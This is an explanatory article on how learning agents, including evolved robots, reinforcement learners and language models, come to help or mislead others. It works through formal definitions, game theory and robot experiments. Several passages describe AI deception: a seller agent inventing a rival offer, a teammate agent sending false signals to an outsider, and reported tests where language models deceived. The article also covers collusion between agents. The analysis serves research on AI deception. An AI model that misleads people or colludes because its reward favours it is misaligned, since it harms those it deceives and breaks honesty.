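# Altruism and deception in learned AI agents: what multi-agent experiments show

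## What counts as altruism, deception and learning without guidance

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions based on its situation. Examples include a simulated robot looking for food, a player in a computer game, and a language model that haggles by email. Many agents learn what to do from data or reward, whereas older programs followed hand-written rules. When researchers have put several learning agents in one environment, some have helped others to their own detriment, and some have misled others. The question is whether they learned to do this without being told to.

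Much of the disagreement over the answer is about what the words mean. Biologists call some ants altruistic, but most do not mean that the ants care about anyone. Some researchers count a poker bluff as deception, while others want evidence that the bluffer meant to create a false belief. "By themselves" has the widest range of meanings. It can mean that no human typed the instruction, or that nothing in the agent's training pushed it toward the behavior, which is a much stronger claim.

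### Giving up one point so that another gains three

An agent behaves altruistically when its action leaves another agent better off and itself worse off. For example, agent A behaves altruistically if it gives up 1 point in a game so that agent B gains 3, and the action has no further effect on either agent's points. The definition comes from evolutionary biology, where gains and losses are measured in offspring rather than points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that only the consequences matter. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns its neighbours but raises its own chance of attack, and biologists call this altruism regardless of what the monkey is thinking.

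West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, distinguish altruism from mutual benefit, where both parties gain, selfishness, where the actor gains at the other's expense, and spite, where both lose. They require that gains and losses be measured over a whole lifetime and in absolute terms, so doing worse than one's neighbour does not in itself count as a loss.

If B returns the favour in the next round, A has given up 1 point and received 3, so it finishes 2 points ahead, though an experimenter who looked only at the first round would still record a sacrifice. This is reciprocity, helping those who help in return. A can expect to benefit even if B might not return the favour. If B does so with probability *p*, A's expected gain is 3*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. Biologists usually call this "reciprocal altruism", which West and colleagues regard as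 a misnomer because the helper benefits in the end.

If the two agents share the benefit, helping can leave the helper better off. In an example from *Social semantics*, the benefit is three times the cost and the pair splits it equally, so A gives up 1 point, gets 1.5 back and gains half a point overall, whatever its partner does. A still does worse than B, and some biologists call this "weak altruism", but self-interest would be enough to make the behaviour spread. Designers of artificial agents often produce a similar effect with a shared reward, a training signal that depends partly or wholly on what an agent's group achieves. If the signal is the average of the two scores, A's loss of 1 and B's gain of 3 raise it by 1, so training rewards A for giving even though A loses points. A claim of altruism has to specify which measure it uses, such as points or reward, and the literature is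 often imprecise about this. *Social semantics* warns that the label "strong reciprocity" covers acts that benefit the actor as well as acts that leave it worse off, yet *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) uses the same label as its proof that certain models are altruistic.

The gains can also come from a third agent, C. A gives up 1 point and B takes 3 from C; next time B gives up 1 and A takes 3 from C. A and B each finish 2 points ahead and C finishes 6 behind. This is collusion, meaning cooperation among agents that harms someone outside the group. If B never returns the favour, A's act is altruism towards B even though C loses, so calling an act altruistic does not imply approval.

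Cooperation is the broadest of these terms. It covers any behavior that leaves a group better off than if each member had acted selfishly, and it may or may not benefit the agent that cooperates. West and colleagues would exclude accidental benefits, such as elephant dung feeding dung beetles, because elephants don't produce it for that reason. Cooperation is hard to achieve in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. The example becomes a social dilemma as soon as both agents can give. If both give, each gains 2 points, but each would do better by keeping its own point, whatever the other does. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this form.

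Psychological altruism, by contrast, depends on motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* presents the standard account, which requires an ultimate desire for another's good, meaning one that does not serve some further desire of one's own. Neither sort of altruism implies the other. A parent who wants a child to flourish for the child's own sake is psychologically altruistic, though helping one's offspring normally raises one's own reproductive success. The philosopher Birch gives the reverse case of a diseased ant that leaves its colony and dies alone, which lowers the risk of infection for the rest, though the ant has no concern for anyone.

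The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz, whose view the encyclopedia entry describes, hold that a desire for another's good still counts as altruistic if the creature acquired it because having it brought rewards. They call such altruism "non-classical" because the desire has a selfish source. Any helpful aim that an agent acquired through reinforcement learning would fall into that class. Scores in a game cannot show whether present agents have aims in the required sense, so experimenters measure what agents give. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) states the usual reasoning: a purely self-interested agent would transfer nothing, so researchers commonly treat the size of the transfer as the degree of altruism. This inference holds only where the giver gets nothing in return. From here on, "altruism" without an adjective means the behaviour.

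### False signals, silence and bluffs

A different game illustrates deception. Three points are in one of two boxes. A can see which one, B has to choose a box, and A keeps the points if B chooses the empty one. A can point to the empty box, which is a false signal, or keep quiet, which is concealment, the withholding of information without any false signal. A can also mislead B by saying something true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she was out with him the night before.

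On the traditional definition, Mary has not lied, because a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Silence is not a lie either, unless the parties agreed beforehand that it would mean something. It is less clear whether silence can deceive. The abstract of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists as disputed whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or may consist in keeping people from true ones. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* offers a compromise, under which withholding information counts as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. Since the dispute is open, it is safer to record concealment separately than to count it as deception.

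A bluff is a false signal of strength, such as a large bet on a weak hand. Although it misleads opponents for gain, the rules of the game allow it and the players expect it. Bluffing well at poker shows that a machine can exploit hidden information, but it is poor evidence of how the machine would act where people expect honesty.

A falsehood alone does not count as deception, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists jokes, fiction, role play and plain error as cases in which someone says something false without lying. Language models also hallucinate, which means they fluently invent things, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes three signs that a falsehood is strategic: it is more likely when it would benefit the model, it recurs in similar situations, and it demonstrably changes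 what the receiver believes and does. An invented reference that happens to please a user does not reliably show any of these signs.

Definitions of deception differ most over intent. The standard view in philosophy is that to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally. Biologists cannot apply that definition to the fork-tailed drongo, a bird whose false alarm calls Birch treats as the biological analogue of human deception, so they need a functional one. Functional deception is a signal or act that causes a false belief or a mistaken response in another and persists because it benefits the sender. Intentional deception also requires the agent to cause the false belief on purpose and to represent what the other believes. Heather Roff noted early on, in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, that whether AI agents can deceive depends on the definition. If deception requires a theory of mind,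 a grasp of what others know and want, then the agents of that time could not deceive. But they could still learn to hide resources or give false information without understanding what deception is.

Chen and colleagues define deception functionally, as a sequence. A sender emits a signal, the receiver forms a belief, and the receiver then acts in a way that is reasonable given that belief and that benefits or could benefit the sender. The last condition is that the receiver's belief differs from the sender's. This brings the sender's beliefs back into a definition meant to avoid mental states, and it requires some way to tell what a machine believes.

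### The definition of Ward and colleagues

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt met that need in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) by defining belief and intention through behaviour. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition, and the proposition is false,
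3. S does not believe the proposition.

On this account, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true and would act differently had it observed that the claim is false. If it would act the same either way, we cannot tell from its behaviour what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, similarly attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so lets us predict what the system will do.

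*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for it, were that action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if the money had been certain to arrive anyway. He foresaw the loss of the car but did not intend it, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

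*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the full definition to a small war game. A defender is either strong or weak, and the attacker cannot see which. The attacker would attack a weak defender but not a strong one. A weak defender acts in a way that leads the attacker not to attack. The attacker counts as believing that the defender is strong because it acts as it would if it had observed strength, and would have attacked if it had observed weakness. This belief is false, and the defender does not share it. The defender also intended the attacker's decision, because it would have no reason to prefer this behaviour to any other if the attacker were certain not to attack anyway. All three conditions therefore hold, and checking them does not require inspecting the defender's program.

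Deception under this definition does not require lying, so Mary's remark about Valentino counts. An agent that repeats a falsehood it believes is not deceiving, and neither is a machine that acts at random. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a device that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. One time in four, it trades and denies it. The record looks like fraud, but the device intends nothing, because it would toss the same coins whatever effect its words had on the listener.

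The definition requires S to intend to influence T's decision, but S could satisfy it without representing T's beliefs, as long as S's behaviour depends in the right way on what T will do. It therefore falls between functional deception and full intentional deception. According to Ward and colleagues, intention inferred from behaviour matches intention in the agent's own model of the world only if the agent is robustly optimal, which means roughly that it keeps choosing the best action when the experimenter changes its surroundings. Learned agents often fail to do this, so a negative result may only show that the agent adapts badly.

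### How the agents learn

Three procedures produce nearly all the agents at issue, and human guidance enters each of them at a different place.

**Selection over generations** works on a population. Each agent carries a genome, such as a list of numbers that sets how strongly a robot's sensors drive its wheels. The agents act, a program scores them, and the high scorers leave more copies in the next generation, with small random changes. In the simplest set-ups, no individual learns during its life. Humans choose the score, the world, the sensors and often who meets whom, and selection shapes the behaviour. The agents have no examples to imitate, so "extrapolating patterns" can only mean that a response that worked for an agent's ancestors also works in a similar situation. "Deciding without human guidance" means that the evolved controller turns sensor readings into movements with no person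 steering. Relatedness, which measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to carry the same genes, matters a great deal in such populations because a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to other carriers.

**Reinforcement learning** changes a single agent by trial and error. The agent has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action given what the agent observes, and in modern work the policy is usually a neural network, a large adjustable formula whose numbers are called weights. The agent acts, receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that actions followed by higher reward become more probable. What counts is usually the total over time,

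r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This innocuous setting can decide whether an agent learns reciprocity. If B repays A's favour fifty steps later, the 3 points are worth about 1.8 to A when γ is 0.99, more than the 1 point A gave up. When γ is 0.9 they are worth less than 0.02. Nobody told the second agent to be selfish, but somebody chose γ. Many experimenters also use self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself, so that its partners improve along with it and share its habits.

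Here the designer guides the agent mainly through the reward. Extrapolation means applying the policy to observations that never occurred in training. Researchers call it generalisation when learned behaviour carries over to new partners, tasks or settings. Deciding without guidance means that no one demonstrated or labelled the right move, not that the agent chose its own goal.

**Language models** are first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of human writing. This training adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Further training turns the model into an assistant. People write example answers for it to imitate, or compare pairs of its answers, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind more frequent. Developers also reward models for finishing tasks that a program can check.

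A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. As Shkolnikov describes it, the text so far determines the model's state, the state determines a score for every possible next token, and a selection rule, often a weighted random draw, picks one and adds it to the text. The model can still adapt within a conversation, because each new message changes the text from which it computes the next token. Through this in-context learning, it can stop trusting a partner who cheated in round two without any change to its weights. When tokens are drawn at random, a model whose scores strongly favour the honest answer will occasionally produce the dishonest one, so a single false statement shows little about what the model prefers.

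A language model starts by extrapolating patterns from its training text, which includes many accounts of human generosity and fraud, both real and fictional. It can recombine these patterns in situations that no author described. "Deciding without human guidance" usually means only that no person approved each step, since a person still wrote the prompt that assigns the model its role and goal.

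### Four questions for every experiment

Since guidance can enter in so many places, a report that agents "spontaneously" helped or lied needs checking for whether the reward favoured the behaviour, the training data contained it, anyone requested it, or the rules required it. The less these apply, the more spontaneous the behaviour is.

Experimenters sometimes ask for altruism or deception directly. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used prompts telling a model to stress helping others "even when it involves personal sacrifice, cost, or risk to yourself", in order to draw out altruistic responses to contrast with self-interested ones. Generosity after such a prompt measures how well the model follows instructions. Experimenters can also ask indirectly, by giving an agent a goal that it can reach only by misleading someone.

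The same behavior can mean different things depending on what produced it. For example, agent A might give up 1 point so that agent B gains 3, or an agent selling a used car might tell a buyer that somebody else has offered more when nobody has.

| If the answer is yes | A gives 1 so that B gains 3 | The seller invents a rival offer |
|---|---|---|
| The reward paid for it | Training paid A the pair's average score. Giving was profitable, and A found that out. | Training paid the seller for a high price. Lying paid, and the seller found that out. |
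| The training data contained it | A may be reproducing what people write about fair sharing. | The seller may be reproducing a familiar haggling trick. |
| Someone requested it | A follows instructions. | The seller follows instructions, and the lie is the prompter's idea. |
| The rules required it | A had no other legal move, so the gift shows nothing about A. | The game assigned the seller the part of a cheat, so the lie shows only that it can play one. |

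A result can still be informative when the reward favoured the behaviour. If a seller agent was rewarded for getting a high price, and the reward had no term for lying, the experiment shows that training led the agent to lie, which anyone planning to deploy such an agent would want to know. But the result does not support the claim that the agent would lie when lying brings no gain.

The training-data question is hardest to answer for language models. Unlike evolved robots, they learn from so much human writing that almost no social behaviour is certainly absent from it, and developers seldom publish the full contents. Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. Starace and colleagues, reviewing tests in which language models deceived, stress that no researcher had specified deception as an objective and no reward had encouraged it, and conclude that the models developed it as a means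 to other ends. Shkolnikov calls this kind of inference "emergence misattribution" and compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script, where the listener is deceived but the strategy came from the script. Taken to its limit, Shkolnikov's standard looks too strict to be useful, since everything a trained network does comes from its training or its context, and people also learn to lie from other people. But the warning is sound for the many experiments in which the prompt gives the model both a role and a motive.

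Experimenters can test whether the seller's lie is deception by changing the conditions of the car sale. They can remove the instruction to get the best price, or pay a commission that doesn't depend on the price. They can also let the buyer see that there are no other offers. If the seller still invents rival buyers under these conditions, the lie was probably a habit of speech picked up from text about selling cars. If the seller stops lying exactly when the lie can no longer influence the buyer, the case for deception as Ward and his co-authors define it becomes much stronger, though this would not show where the seller learned to lie.

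## When theory predicts helping and misleading

Evolution makes behaviours that increase offspring more common, and reinforcement learning does the same for behaviours that increase reward. In a simple enough game, we can therefore calculate whether helping or misleading will spread without assuming anything about what the agents want. Real environments are more complicated than the small games below, but the calculations show which features of a set-up push agents towards each behaviour.

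### Hamilton's rule and shared reward

A gene that makes its carriers help others at their own expense seems bound to die out, because the carriers leave fewer offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s when it does not. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, which goes on to try the rule out on simulated robots, give the condition for altruism to spread as

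rb − c > 0

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness of the two. If c is 1 and b is 3, helping spreads when r is above one third. Full siblings, at 1/2, pass this test and cousins, at 1/8, do not.

The derivation in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* starts from the fact that a gene becomes more common when its carriers leave more offspring than average. Carrying the gene reduces an individual's offspring by c, and having partners who carry it adds b. Carriers' partners are more likely than non-carriers' partners to have the gene, by the amount r, so carriers gain rb more offspring from their partners' help than non-carriers do. Their net advantage is rb − c. The partners don't have to be family. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that r can be positive for other reasons, such as a "greenbeard" gene that gives its carriers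 a visible mark and makes them help anyone else who has the mark.

Biologists still disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) reports that they agree it works when costs and benefits simply add up and do not depend on what the other individual does. Van Veelen argues that when they do depend on it, the same algebra can still produce a true equation, but its b and c no longer describe fixed effects of the behaviour.

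In reinforcement learning, a shared reward can do the work of relatedness. Take a donation game in which each of two agents can pay c so that the other gains b. A gives with probability x and B gives with probability y, so on average A scores by − cx points and B scores bx − cy. Now let A's reward be its own points plus w times B's points:

reward = (by − cx) + w(bx − cy) = (wb − c)x + (b − wc)y

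A controls only x. Raising x raises the reward when wb > c, whatever B does, so a learner that follows its reward will end up always giving. This is Hamilton's rule with w in place of r. In the earlier example of an agent rewarded with the average of two scores, w is 1, because halving both scores does not change which action is better. If the reward is the agent's lead over its partner, w is −1, and the agent gains by giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of its partner's.

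However, r and w differ in an important way. An ant that helps its sisters leaves fewer offspring of its own, while an agent with a large enough w loses points but gains reward by giving. An agent with w = 0 never gains by giving in this game, so if it still gives after long training, something other than the game's reward must explain it.

Whether playing against copies of itself has the same effect on an agent as relatedness depends on how training assigns reward. Suppose an agent that gives loses c points and its partner gains b, where b is larger than c. If an experimenter scores a whole policy by how well two copies of it do together, a policy that gives with probability x earns (b − c)x per copy, so selection favours giving. But the usual reinforcement learning update credits each copy's action only with that copy's own reward and treats the partner as part of the environment. Giving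 then only lowers the giver's reward, so both copies learn to keep their points.

Helping can also be harder to learn in a large group. When the reward is the average score of 100 agents, a gift that takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient's score raises the reward by only 0.02. The other 99 agents' choices move the average far more, so the learner may need a great many trials to detect the benefit of giving.

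### Why independent learners stop cooperating

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let p be the probability that a learner cooperates and q the probability that its partner does. The learner's expected payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A learner that uses gradient ascent changes p in whichever direction raises this payoff. The payoff changes with p at a rate of 3q − 5q − (1 − q), or −(1 + q). This gradient is negative for every possible q, so the learner always moves towards defection, and it moves fastest when its partner is most cooperative.

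Suppose both players start by cooperating half the time, which gives each an average of 2.25 points. Each then lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.35. If only one had done this, its average would have risen to about 2.48. Because both did, each player's average falls to about 1.93. Each learner's step was correct given the evidence it had, but further steps of the same kind take both down to 1 point each.

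A shared reward can reverse the drift, but in this game the w needed depends on the partner. Raising p increases the partner's payoff at the rate 4 − q, so cooperating increases an agent's reward when w(4 − q) > 1 + q. That requires w above 1/4 against a partner who always defects and above 2/3 against one who always cooperates. Van Veelen's caveat concerns this kind of dependence. With w at 1/2, two learners that start even slightly different end up with one cooperating every time for 0 points and the other defecting every time for 5. An experimenter who saw only the final behaviour might call one agent an altruist and the other a cheat, although both had the same reward function and learning rule.

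### Stable cooperation that learners may never find

Repeating the game gives the players a reason to cooperate that does not depend on shared reward. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, and let γ again be the discount factor on later rewards. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses the same sums, with the chance of another round as the discount. Cooperation is at least as good when

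3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying through by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ has to be at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the threat is too weak to sustain cooperation.

In the donation game, the same calculation gives γb ≥ c, which is Hamilton's rule with γ, the weight on the future, in place of relatedness. Such cooperation is reciprocity, not altruism, and the same calculation applies to two sellers who collude to keep prices high.

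Cooperation is stable only in the sense that two players who already cooperate under this threat have no reason to stop. Permanent defection is also stable, at any γ. Game theorists have proved that long repeated games have a vast number of these stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that this result does not predict which outcome a population will reach.

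In their model, a learner gains from cooperating slightly more often only when kb > c. Here c is what the learner loses each time it cooperates, b is what it gains when its partner cooperates, and k is how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. But a new agent with random settings has usually not learned to respond to its partner's last move, so k is about zero for that partner, which learns to defect. Once nearly all agents defect, they rarely encounter cooperation and so have little chance to learn how to respond to it.

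Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that started with random strategies and adjusted them by the gradient of their own payoff, with b twice c. When all the agents learned at the same speed, the population ended in permanent defection. When the speeds varied widely, it ended in "generous tit-for-tat", in which agents always return cooperation and sometimes forgive defection. This happened because some slow learners began with a strong tendency to return cooperation and still had it after the fast learners had stopped forgiving defection. Cooperating with these slow learners earned a higher payoff, so the rest gradually returned to cooperation. The agents were equally selfish in both cases. They had an unrealistic advantage, however, because each could calculate its exact gradient against the entire population. Small random errors in learning also rescued cooperation in a large population,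 but not between two agents playing alone, which is the setup many experiments use.

Agents that learn from sampled experience do no better. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained pairs of agents with a memory of one round on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found robust cooperation only when the payoffs were changed so that cooperating was the better move anyway. The paper attributes this to simple defection having a larger basin of attraction, meaning learning leads to it from more starting points.

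Learners can also lose cooperation after they reach it. When everyone cooperates, agents almost never punish, so there is little pressure to keep punishment as a response. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), where each agent could simulate the other before moving, learning pushed agents that started close to conditional cooperation towards cooperating unconditionally. This weakens the threat that made cooperation worthwhile.

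Biologists know a version of this problem. According to *Evolution of Cooperation* (Ale, Brown and Sullivan, 2013), reciprocity can be stable once it is common and still be unable to spread among defectors, but it gets started much more easily when combined with relatedness. Suppose, with the payoffs above and γ at 0.9, that a large population of defectors includes a few reciprocators, who cooperate until someone defects on them. Against a defector, a reciprocator gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 9. Two defectors get 10 each, and two reciprocators get 30 each. If reciprocators meet their own kind with probability r, they do better than the defectors when 30r + 9(1 − r) > 10, so r only has to be above 1/21. In a single-round game it would have to be above 1/3.

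Machine learning researchers have mostly tried other remedies. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), for example, uses learners that take into account how their moves will change what a partner learns.

### Messages that cost nothing

Whether agents mislead one another depends on how far their interests differ and on what the listener knows. In the classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects both. The message itself doesn't change either one's payoff and binds neither of them, so economists call it cheap talk.

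In the standard example, the truth is a number t, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The receiver chooses a number y and loses (y − t)², so it wants y to be as close to t as possible. The sender loses (y − t − β)², so it wants y to be higher than t by a fixed bias β, which both players know. For example, the sender could be an adviser who always wants somewhat more spending than the minister does.

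Complete honesty cannot last, because if the receiver believed every report, the sender would report t + β and get exactly the decision it wanted. A receiver who expected this would subtract β, the sender would add more, and the reports would soon carry no information.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the sender reports only whether t is below or above some cutoff, as in a worked version of the example from MIT OpenCourseWare. On hearing "low", the receiver chooses the middle of the lower range, which is half the cutoff. On hearing "high", it chooses the middle of the upper range. For the sender to have no reason to misreport, it must be indifferent between the two decisions when t is exactly at the cutoff, so the cutoff plus β has to lie halfway between them. Solving this gives

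cutoff = 1/2 − 2β

With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the decisions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both decisions. At β = 1/4, the cutoff reaches zero, the "low" range disappears, and the receiver can do no better than ignore the sender. When the bias is small enough, more than two messages can carry meaning. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several values of β, where informativeness is how much of the receiver's expected loss the messages remove.

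| Bias β | Messages with distinct meanings | Share of the receiver's loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One for every value | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

Crawford and Sobel prove that, in general, the sender's message reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The more the sender's and receiver's interests diverge, the less the message reveals, but the receiver is not deceived. When it hears "high" in the case with β = 0.1, it chooses 0.65, which is too high if the truth is 0.4 and too low if the truth is 0.9, but right on average. No message can systematically mislead a receiver that knows the sender's strategy and reasons correctly, because its belief after each message is the average of the truths that lead to that message.

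A learning sender behaves rather differently from this equilibrium. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) used a Q-learning program as the sender. Such a program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message in each situation and usually sends one with a high estimate. The receiver always knew the program's current strategy and responded as well as possible. With no bias, the program learned messages that captured at least 98% of the possible benefit, even when it began with meaningless ones. With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, its strategy never stabilized. Over much of the range of values, it kept learning to send the message that belonged to a higher value, the receiver lowered the value it inferred from that message, and the program switched to another. Yet both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel. The constant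 incentive to exaggerate therefore did not produce successful deception, but the receiver in this model adjusted immediately to every change in the sender's strategy. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower receiver would face more extreme messages, which might eventually become useless.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, for instance because the receiver can check any claim. In the simplest of these models, a sender cannot hide bad information by staying silent. Suppose a seller can either prove the quality of a car or say nothing. Buyers assume that a silent seller's car is of average quality among the cars whose sellers stay silent, so anyone with a better car than that shows the proof. This lowers the average, so the sellers of the next-best cars show proof too, until only the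 seller of the worst car stays silent. The argument breaks down if buyers cannot tell whether a seller has any proof, because a silent seller may simply have none to show.

### One bluff in three

Poker players have directly opposed interests, but a bet is not cheap talk, because a bluffer who gets caught loses money. Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a simplified version of the game in *The Endgame in Poker*. Two players put $1 each into the pot. Player I draws a card that is either a sure winner or a sure loser, and only Player I sees it. Player I can then bet $2, the size of the pot, or decline to bet, in which case the better hand takes the pot. If Player I bets, Player II can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

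Player I should obviously bet with a winning card. To find out how often to bluff, let f be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call costs Player II $2 and wins $4 if the bet is a bluff, so on average it brings

4f − 2(1 − f)

which is zero when f is one third. If Player I bluffs less often than that, Player II can safely fold to every bet. If Player I bluffs more often, Player II should call every time. At exactly one bluff in three, Player II has no way to profit from knowing the strategy. A similar calculation shows that Player II should call half the time, because a bluff wins $2 when Player II folds and loses $2 when Player II calls.

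If one card in four is a winner, then in 24 hands Player I bets on all 6 winning cards and on 3 of the 18 losing ones. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same bluffing rate for this case, one losing hand in six. If Player I is honest, Player II folds to every bet, and Player I loses an average of 50 cents a hand. Bluffing at the right rate cuts that loss to 25 cents. The gain comes from the winning cards, because an opponent who has to worry about bluffs will sometimes pay to see them, while the bluffs themselves do no better than giving up the hand.

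The same ratio holds in John von Neumann's model, where hands range continuously from worst to best instead of depending on two kinds of card. *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) gives the best strategy with a pot-sized bet as betting the top two ninths of hands and the bottom one ninth, so one bet in three is a bluff. A program trained only to win money at poker thus has a reason to learn bluffing, even with no reward for misleading people and no examples of it.

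Player II in this game knows exactly how often Player I bluffs but is still wrong on particular hands, which is compatible with not being fooled on average. A record of successful bluffs is therefore not enough to show that the loser misunderstood anything about the opponent.

### When a false signal pays

Lying gains the sender more when the receiver is less capable than these models assume. In the earlier two-box game, A keeps the three points if B chooses the empty box. Suppose B follows A's pointing with probability s and otherwise picks at random. A then gets 1.5 points on average if it stays silent and 1.5(1 + s) if it points to the empty box. A false signal therefore raises A's average score whenever s is above zero, and A will learn to send one. B's best response is to stop trusting A, and once s reaches zero, lying gains A nothing. How long deception lasts depends on how quickly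 B learns, how much it remembers, and whether it can recognise A when they meet again.

Senders can gain by lying even to a capable receiver if most senders are honest. Suppose a receiver gains 3 points by acting on a true tip and loses 6 by acting on a false one. If a fraction ℓ of tips are false, trusting every tip gains the receiver an average of 3(1 − ℓ) − 6ℓ points per tip, which is positive as long as ℓ is below one third. Below that level, a receiver who cannot tell liars from honest senders does best to believe everyone, so every lie works. This success encourages more lying, until trust no longer benefits receivers. A population may therefore contain a steady minority of liars even though every receiver behaves sensibly.

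New situations also make deception possible, because the receiver has had no chance to learn what a signal means in them. An agent trained among honest partners may keep trusting a dishonest stranger, particularly if its weights no longer change. Equilibrium theory is of limited help here. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) discusses opponents who make a move that they would never make in equilibrium. Many replies to such a move can be consistent with the same equilibrium, and some are much worse than others against that opponent.

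### One reward that produces both behaviours

The same reward can lead an agent to help partners who share its interests and mislead those who don't. Let A and B be teammates, each rewarded with the sum of their points, so that w is 1, and let C be an outsider. They play the two-box game, except that A now loses 1 point for pointing at a box.

In some rounds, B chooses a box and keeps whatever is in it. If A stays silent, B finds the 3 points half the time, so the team averages 1.5. If A points to the right box, B gets 3 points and A loses 1, so the team gets 2. A therefore learns to point truthfully. In other rounds, C chooses, and B collects the points if C misses them. Silence again gives the team an average of 1.5. If C trusts A completely, the team gets 2 when A points to the empty box, so A learns to do that. This false signal is both functional deception of C and altruism towards B,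 because A loses 1 point and B benefits.

The weight w that makes A help its teammate also makes it deceive the outsider. If w were zero, A would have no reason to point in either kind of round. Raising w would not stop the lie, but giving C's points enough weight in A's reward would. If that weight is v, lying to a fully trusting C changes A's reward by 1.5(1 − v) − 1, which is negative when v is above one third.

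Lying is also no longer worthwhile for A if C follows A's signals less than two thirds of the time. The calculation does not determine how much C will trust A, because that depends on how C learned and which agents it met before. It also does not show that A will discover either signal when it has thousands of possible actions instead of three, or that A will treat a new teammate as it treated B. For a language model, even w is unknown, because no designer set a weight on other agents' points, and researchers can only estimate one from the model's behavior.

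## Robots and digital organisms that evolved to share, conceal and mislead

The theory predicts that helping spreads among relatives and that a sender can exploit receivers who adapt slowly. The roboticist Dario Floreano, the biologist Laurent Keller and their colleagues in Lausanne tested such predictions by breeding small robots in computer simulation for hundreds of generations. When they loaded evolved controllers into real robots, the robots behaved the same way.

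### Ten robots, one food source and a blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed ten robots in a square arena three metres wide, with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not itself change a robot's score. But only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its place.

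The controller was a tiny neural network. Its ten inputs, eight from the camera and two from the floor sensors, connected directly to three outputs, which drove the two tracks and the light. The genome listed the strengths of these 30 connections, which were random in the first generation. No robot learned during its life. A program ran 100 colonies at a time for 500 generations, mixing and mutating the genomes of the robots it selected.

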